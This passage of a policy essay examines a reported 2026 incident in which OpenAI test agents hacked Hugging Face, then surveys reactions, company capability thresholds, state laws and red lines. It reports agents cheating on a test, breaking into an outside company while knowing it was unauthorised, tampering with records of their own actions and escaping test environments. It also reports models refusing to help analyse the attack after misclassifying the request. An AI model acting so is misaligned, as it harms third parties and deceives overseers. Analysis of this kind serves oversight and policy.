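Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, saw the incident as a wake-up call about losing control of AI. If nobody could contain this model, he asked in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), what should people expect of much more powerful ones? Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, thought talk of rebellion was wrong. "It's not gone rogue," he said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026); OpenAI had set the agent a task, and it had cheated. Hobbhahn accepted that the model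 might not have had malicious goals of its own, but he still called it rogue because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task.

The investigations in August gave each of them some support. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed. This fits Woodward's reading, since the agents misbehaved most where they had no honest way to succeed. But METR and Redwood found that the agents could produce the expected answers within hours of making contact. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate, and they tampered with records of their own actions. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to fool.

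Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on anyway, while others refused to take part. Cheating therefore explains the motive well enough. The incident is still just as worrying, because agents that recognise a limit, ignore it and hide what they did are much of what people fear about losing control of AI.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, put more weight on poor isolation. She told Booth that such test environments are notoriously insecure, and that this one was never truly sealed because it could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect their systems from the internet. OpenAI's own tests support her emphasis on precautions. The rate at which the model attacked computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions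 and software used in ChatGPT. But a company that ran a hundred times as many agents would still see about as many attacks as before.

An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that the incident looked from the outside like a big warning shot, but that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". The day before OpenAI disclosed the hack, it said it had shut down another internal system after an escape. Staff had patched each weakness as they found it, much as shuttle engineers had grown used to damaged seals.

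Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, understood the economist Tyler Cowen to be taking some comfort from how little harm the agents had done. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander replied that the first cloud of a hurricane may bring only light rain. A simple calculation supports his point. Suppose someone thinks two views equally likely: that such escapes are always minor, and that one in ten is disastrous. After a minor first escape, they should lower the probability of the second view only from 50 to 47 per cent.

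### Did people learn of it?

To work as a fire alarm, an event has to reach people, show them that others are taking it seriously, and get them to act. The July incident reached people in government and the AI industry. By 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. In September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the summer's events a "warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

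The disclosure also led other companies to look for incidents of their own. Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had hacked three outside organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in early August.

Some earlier events had done more harm and attracted less attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes how, between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed deep in a 244-page document that Mythos Preview had escaped from a test environment. The post suggests that the July incident attracted more attention partly because it made a good story and partly because the companies themselves stressed that it mattered.

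If that is right, whether people noticed depended little on the amount of harm and mostly on the company at fault deciding to raise the alarm. State laws did not require OpenAI to disclose the hack, and it could have described the problem more quietly. Hugging Face's announcement would still have been public, but nobody outside OpenAI had identified the attacker.

The general public's reaction to the news is harder to judge. In October, a poll by the research centre AP-NORC found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. But about half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, so the incident may have confirmed existing worries more than it created new ones.

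### Did they know that others took it seriously?

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that they wanted a way to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now.

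More than 1,200 people eventually signed the letter, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Amodei added his name after it appeared. Altman did not sign at first, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The letter came closer than anything before it to ending pluralistic ignorance inside the companies. Alexander argued that it gave employees common knowledge that their bosses approved of talk about slowing down. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the publication Transformer, thought its main purpose was to create common knowledge among companies that each might be willing to stop if the others did.

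The embarrassment had still not disappeared. A copy of the first day's list, kept by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Anonymous signatures show colleagues that many people are worried, but not that it is safe for a particular person to admit it.

To slow down, a company also needs to be confident that all its rivals will act, not just that they are worried. Suppose a company will slow down only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that its three main rivals will too. If it thinks each has a 70 per cent chance of slowing down, and that their decisions are independent, it is only 34 per cent sure that all three will (0.7³). A sincere public statement might raise each chance to 90 per cent, but the company would still be only 73 per cent sure of all three. It would need to be about 97 per cent sure of each rival, which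 probably requires a way to check what the others do. This helps explain why the signatories asked for tools instead of promises.

Public warnings became stronger in the autumn. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits his resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety. Days later, on 12 September, Amodei published his call for a slowdown. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet, and he urged every leading company to act as if the July incident had happened to it. On 24 November Axios reported that many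 employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

By the end of the year, people in the industry knew that many of their colleagues and rivals were worried, but they disagreed about the right response. Khlaaf wanted better isolation, and the letter's signatories wanted a way to slow down. Hugging Face drew a different lesson from the attack. The leading American models had refused to help analyse it because their safeguards misclassified the request as hacking, so Hugging Face had used a Chinese model that anyone can download. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that within a week of the disclosure, the chipmaker Nvidia had formed an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Altman was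 in Washington the same week to press for the quick release of OpenAI's latest model, one of the models involved in the hack.

Others denied that there was anything to respond to. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Users of the social network Bluesky told Platformer's editor that the hack was a marketing stunt, or that software without intentions was nothing to worry about. OpenAI may well have enjoyed describing its models as powerful, but it also admitted to losing control of them and interrupted its own training, which it is unlikely to have done just for publicity. David Sacks objected on political grounds. According to Axios, he called the legislation that Amodei outlined in November "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they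 are supposed to restrain.

### Did anyone behave differently?

OpenAI changed its conduct most, and the changes match the faults that the incident exposed. It locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe kind of alert, staff no longer need proof of danger to stop a test, and should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

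OpenAI also stopped work that summer on a different model, Astra, because its hacking skill had passed a critical level, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. That pause was not a response to the hack. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2, so neither pause kept new models off the market for long.

Support for a slowdown had also been growing before July. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April had drawn the US government into deciding which models companies could release. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, described political institutions as very slow. The July letter was about automated AI research, which had little to do with the hack. It had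 more than a thousand signatures by the first day, so the organisers may have started before OpenAI's disclosure. The incident probably made more people willing to sign and leaders more willing to listen, but a similar letter might well have appeared without it.

The hack's role is clearer in Amodei's September essay, where it was one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and the evaluators have since started work.

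The US government's main response that autumn was a voluntary agreement that asked companies to be more careful but not to slow down. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, two months after the hack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

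The most striking sacrifice came on 30 November, when Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, so it should not be counted as a direct response to one. The hack may have contributed indirectly, since it had helped convince him that the industry was moving too fast.

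Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this figure is slightly too low. Both judgements can be right, because Anthropic risks losing ground to its rivals, but its other research and theirs continue, so the frontier hardly slows. The delay is therefore more useful for showing that Anthropic means what it says than for slowing AI development.

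A longer wait between building a model and using it to help build the next one would have more effect. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping to this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei has proposed legally requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay full automation by about two months.

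## What have thresholds in company policies and laws achieved?

When Anthropic delayed its next model in November, its leaders made that decision at the time. Capability thresholds are meant to settle such decisions before a company has a finished model to sell and a rival close behind. Since 2023, thresholds have led companies to build real safeguards, and in 2026 one threshold interrupted work on a leading model. But Anthropic, which wrote the first such policy, has repeatedly revised its thresholds as its models approached them. US state laws that build on these policies mostly require companies to disclose information, and they set a very high bar for reporting incidents.

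### One threshold from start to finish

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, then stated safeguards will be in place. OpenAI made such a promise about hacking in its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels of danger, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, explains that a Critical model, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction.

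In August, early evidence suggested that a model called Astra might have reached this level. OpenAI stopped work on it and ran more tests. On 1 September it announced that it believed Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The safeguards included tighter security around research and more monitoring of models' written reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI released the model that autumn as GPT-6 Astra.

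This is roughly how an if-then commitment should work. OpenAI had described a danger in advance, recognised it in a valuable product and paid for precautions before selling the product. But it had left much of its response unspecified. The 2025 version of its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, so it had to work out the conditions for releasing Astra while the release was on hold. By August it was also rewriting the framework.

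The threshold may not deserve all the credit either. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI might have added much of the monitoring after the hack even without the threshold. There is also some doubt about who was applying the rules. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this.

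### The same danger in different words

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but the levels differ. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold at the point where either models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation.

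OpenAI's 2025 framework set its Critical level at a fivefold speed-up in progress, sustained for several months. A model would have to bring about an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The framework's lower level, High, covered a model that helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 used the criterion of whether AI had made progress substantially faster than in the past, but gave no figure.

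On METR's central estimate, capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast in October 2026 as before. A company moving at that speed would be close to Anthropic's threshold, well short of OpenAI's Critical level and arguably past Google DeepMind's, though the comparison is rough because the baselines differ. The three companies could therefore make different announcements even if they were advancing at the same speed, and the public would struggle to tell whether anything had changed.

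The biology thresholds are even vaguer. Anthropic's applies to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High level applies to models that can meaningfully help novices. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the central estimate was that AI multiplied beginners' chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. It is unclear from either company's wording whether an effect of that size would meet its threshold.

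### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures kept the risks acceptable.

Anthropic hoped the policy would lead its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that rivals would copy the idea. When a model reached a threshold, the company hoped to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also hoped that by the time models reached the highest thresholds, governments would be ready to help with protections that no company could build alone.

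The first two hopes largely came true. To meet its own standard, Anthropic developed the classifiers it switched on for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, count 11 other companies that have done so.

Thresholds mostly failed to persuade others. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it could not say whether they had passed them. It also said that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety.

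Anthropic had been adjusting the policy long before that. The 2023 version required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that such abilities, at the level it had described, did not justify the safeguards and should lead to further testing instead. It also replaced fixed tests with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. At the same time, Anthropic admitted some lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving basic elicitation techniques out of other tests.

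On 14 May 2025, eight days before applying its stricter security standard to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic dropped the requirement that the standard stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) than from theft. That is reasonable, as were most of the company's other arguments. Anthropic also added thresholds, including its first for AI research in October 2024. But its rules give outsiders only a weak guarantee if it can relax them just before they apply.

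The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic now has one list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against biological misuse, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights moved to the second list, and the rewrite removed the promise to pause.

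Two conditional promises partly replaced it. They apply once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when a commitment to delay is most needed. Anthropic could still pause in that case, and has written that it would strongly consider doing so.

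### Was it right to drop the pause?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defended the change in a post that Williams and Freund summarise. He argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. He also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force a very costly response.

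Under the decision rule from the biology example, a 5 per cent chance of danger was enough to justify acting when the response was a set of filters and a miss was 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the response is a pause that would do as much harm as it would prevent, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. A pause by one company may also prevent little harm if its rivals carry on, in which case the chance has to be higher still. A company with ambiguous test results could therefore avoid pausing for a long time without lying.

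Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, with reservations. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but from 2024 a footnote let it do so whenever a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they valued the new Risk Reports, which also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

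Their main worry was that, without the promise, Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Dropping it also meant losing a possible signal, since a pause would have shown that Anthropic believed the danger was serious and might have pushed others to act. Others will not react the same way if Anthropic reports that the risk is unacceptable and then justifies going ahead. The critics also pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should lobby harder for regulation. Amodei's legislative proposals in November partly answered that last complaint.

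Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects to the strategy behind the policy. Amodei calls this strategy a "Race to the Top", in which good practice at a leading company pushes the others to match it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that competing at the frontier also pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He thinks this harm outweighs the benefit because he considers the practices at Anthropic's "top" "woefully inadequate". He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts its own interests.

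The record so far partly supports each side. Rivals copied Anthropic's framework and, in some cases, its biological classifiers. They also adopted loopholes. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to keep such thresholds fixed. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Reaching the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. In its rewritten policy two weeks later, Anthropic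 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, based on the speed of AI progress.

The company remained open to some scrutiny after the change. It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its new Risk Reports cover much of the same material. But it moved the threshold just as it was losing confidence that its models were still below it.

In April Anthropic explained that the threshold meant a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which takes more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. A revision on 8 July clarified an ambiguous case. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by at most 10 points a year, and would now improve by only 5 without AI's help but improve by 10 with it. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but only to its previous peak. Under the July wording, progress must reach 20 points a year to meet the threshold. Anthropic chose this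 wording because it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and progress at a steady rate might simply continue without speeding up. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models up to 15 July, a week after the revision. It put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR saw a private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In the policy's example, a normal year of progress equals a ninefold increase in effective compute, so a year at double speed equals an 81-fold increase. At 1.97 times the normal speed, the increase would be about 76-fold, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish that from 81-fold.

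METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale that it had determined it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

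Relying on a forecast was sensible because it gives some lead time, whereas evidence of faster progress arrives after the research that caused it. Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors that it had reached perhaps the most important threshold in its policy, but the filing did not specify which models the company had in mind or when it expected them. METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen because Anthropic had redacted them.

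The determination also supports Karnofsky's point about incentives. Meeting the threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to stop. Its plan instead calls for complete records of AI development, ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and outside review of its Risk Reports. With less to lose, the company was willing to declare the threshold met before it had proof. The same change made the declaration less useful as an alarm, because rivals and governments did not see the company stop anything.

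Anthropic did slow down soon afterwards. It delayed its next model, and Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* on 30 November that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up. Amodei presented these steps as voluntary moves towards the laws he was proposing. The threshold may have influenced them, but the policy did not require them.

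### Counting computing power

To avoid arguments about what a model can do, legislators have mostly based thresholds on the computing power used to train it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which after amendments largely follows California's law, takes effect in January 2027.

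Computing power has advantages as a trigger. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and a model can't distort the measure by deliberately underperforming. Computing power is a fair guide to capability as long as methods stay the same.

Fixed computing thresholds become outdated as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of skill falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in just over two years. By then a developer could build an equally dangerous model without coming under California's law. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but not the extra computing power that can make a model more skilled when it runs. A fixed threshold also covers more and more harmless models as ordinary training runs grow.

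These figures therefore determine which companies have duties, but they are a poor guide to when a model has become dangerous. California relies on the companies to judge that. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes its own capability thresholds, and it faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow the framework. It can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate document to comply with the law, so revising its better-known policy does not by itself change its legal duties.

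### Did OpenAI have to report the hack?

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The common view is that the Hugging Face hack did not qualify as one. The law lists four kinds of incident, and the table compares each with what happened in July.

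| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The July hack |
|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No: nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk coming true | No: the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | No: control was lost, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

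The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The hack clearly falls outside that definition. It is less clear whether the fourth kind applies, because the agents tampered with records of their own actions, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A lawyer for the company could reply that the episode revealed a weakness in one test environment and did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe. The common view is therefore probably right, though the fourth kind leaves some doubt.

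A duty to report would have made little difference in July. OpenAI announced its agents' link to the break-in a day after finding it, well within the 15 days that California allows and the 72 hours that New York will allow. A report under California's SB 53 also wouldn't have alerted the public, because it goes to one state office, which keeps it confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries each year.

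A report would have been more useful in late May, when one of OpenAI's teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A rule that covered containment failures, whether or not they did damage, might have alerted senior staff to this six weeks before the break-in. Three of SB 53's four triggers require actual harm, and two of those require death or injury. Warning shots, by definition, fall short of catastrophe, so a law triggered only by catastrophic harm will miss most of them.

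### What the proposed laws would trigger

Several proposals in the US Congress would go beyond disclosure. According to the publication Transformer, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models based on evaluations. Neither was law in early December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that models can do keeps doubling every four months, it will grow more than twentyfold in that time.

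In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* described a confidential draft in which Anthropic suggested a standard for blocking models, with the same figures that California uses, $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These figures set how severe the harm must be but not how likely, which is the hardest question for a model that nobody has used yet. For example, a 1 per cent chance of 5,000 deaths has the same expected toll as a certainty of 50, but officials could reasonably treat the two very differently.

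A month later, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining five principles for legislation. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) sets out what would trigger each duty. A company would have to assess the risks whenever a frontier model began training or internal use, which would cover models that never reach the public, like the one behind most of the July hack. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release. Evaluators would work inside companies, as bank supervisors work inside banks.

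The fifth principle is a legally binding capability threshold. A regulator would block a model that reached it without matching improvements in safety and security. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh compares the combined effect to a licence to train, which the government could refuse even when no disaster was imminent.

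That would make the developer prove safety, much as Anthropic's old policy did, but an outsider would judge the proof and rivals would face the same rule. At least where the law applies, this would answer the objection that a careful company loses by stopping alone. But the evidence would be no clearer, so the regulator would face the same ambiguous biology tests and the same argument over whether 1.97 is close enough to 2.

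The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one would require less evidence. It would apply when a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, and nobody would have to show that the model is dangerous. There could still be disputes over whether a model is capable enough for the wait to apply, because the answer could depend on the choice of test. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed similarly on saturated tests but very differently on harder ones.

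OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day as Amodei. According to Parekh, they called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, to be raised only as safeguards are shown to work, and revealed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. They proposed no role for government in enforcing the limits.

### Where thresholds have changed conduct

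Thresholds have worked best when the response was affordable and within the company's own power, as with Anthropic's biological classifiers and OpenAI's monitoring of Astra. In February 2026, Anthropic also set itself a non-binding goal that met these conditions, which was to find ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal in October, almost three months early, though this was Anthropic's assessment of its own work.

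Where a threshold called for a pause or for protection against hostile states, Anthropic made its promise conditional before it had to act on it. Its conditional promises to delay have not yet visibly delayed a model, and nobody has tested New York's reporting rules or a government power to stop training. All these measures depend on someone being willing to declare that a threshold has been crossed when the evidence is disputed and saying so has serious drawbacks.

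## Could agreed red lines or shared indicators supply the alarm?

A company that has to declare that it has crossed its own threshold has reasons to wait, and its rivals have reasons to doubt the declaration. Governments and companies could ease both problems by agreeing in advance which warning sign will count and how each will respond. Experiments and recent history suggest that such an agreement can prompt action from people who ignored earlier warnings, provided the sign is precise and comes early enough. Governments have made almost no such agreements about AI. Shared indicators are easier to set up, but they don't oblige anyone to act.

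### Settling the argument in advance

Mountaineers often agree before they set out to turn back at two o'clock, however close the summit is. They decide early because by two o'clock they will be tired, keen to go on and less able to think clearly. The agreement also protects a climber who might look timid for suggesting that they go down, because that climber now only has to point out the time. In the earlier inequality, the agreement lowers the embarrassment E without changing the evidence of danger.

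A red line can work like a climbing party's agreement to turn back at two o'clock. The hour is useful because everyone can check it and it leaves time to get down before dark, even though nothing about the mountain changes at two. An agreement to turn back "when it gets dangerous" would only postpone the argument until the climbers were too tired to have it.

A red line for AI could work the same way. Suppose several governments agreed that no company may release a model that can take over a hospital's network unaided. They could still argue about whether a particular model could do it, but they would already have agreed that it mattered. Each government would also know that the others had accepted the red line, so a confirmed crossing would make it common knowledge that action was due.

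### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how much it matters whether people know where a danger begins. The experiment put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pot, and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. They could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid each member 5 cents, but if the pot held fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

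If everyone buys 15 chips, each student ends with €32.50. If nobody buys any, each ends with €16. A student who buys none while the other nine buy 15 each makes the whole group fail and ends with €22.75, so even a selfish student does better by contributing.

In another version, the spin of a wheel set the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, after the students had bought theirs. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. A €1 chip was then worth €2 to the group but only 20 cents to the student who bought it, so each student was tempted to let the others buy the chips.

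Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range R chips wide, and the others do their share, a student gains from buying a €1 chip when

15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1

which holds as long as R is no more than about 15.8. Cooperation should therefore survive a range of 145 to 155 and fail at 140 to 160. The table gives the results of both papers.

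| Chips needed | Loss per student | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 version each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping, so the prediction was fairly accurate. Uncertainty also made the students much less likely to keep their pledges. When they knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 18 per cent when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

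The students did no worse when they didn't know how large the loss would be. Governments may therefore not need to agree on how bad an AI catastrophe would be, as long as they agree on where the danger starts. Unfortunately, tests of dangerous capabilities have failed to settle where it starts. The students also had an advantage over governments, because the experimenters had told them that the danger was real and what range its starting point lay in.

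Negotiators can choose a precise line even if the true threshold is uncertain. But crossing the negotiated line slightly may do no damage, so the parties can't rely on fear of disaster and must enforce the line themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out.

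Better evidence about a threshold can also arrive after a group has started to act. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell gave groups of six players $40 each and ten rounds in which to fill a common fund. If the fund fell short of a target, the players lost 90 per cent of the money they had left. Groups that knew the target was $120 had, on average, a 90 per cent chance of success, compared with 42 per cent for groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240.

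Before the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 did not help, and these groups had a 38 per cent chance of success. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61 per cent, although with ten groups in each condition the rise could be luck. Most groups with the narrow range still fell short of $132, which would have guaranteed their safety and required about $2 more per player than a $120 target. They seem to have treated the best guess of $120 as a safe limit.

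### A famine with a numerical definition

Aid agencies have had a kind of red line for hunger since before 2011. On their five-step scale, an area is in famine when at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food, more than 30 per cent of young children are acutely malnourished, and more than two people in every 10,000 die each day.

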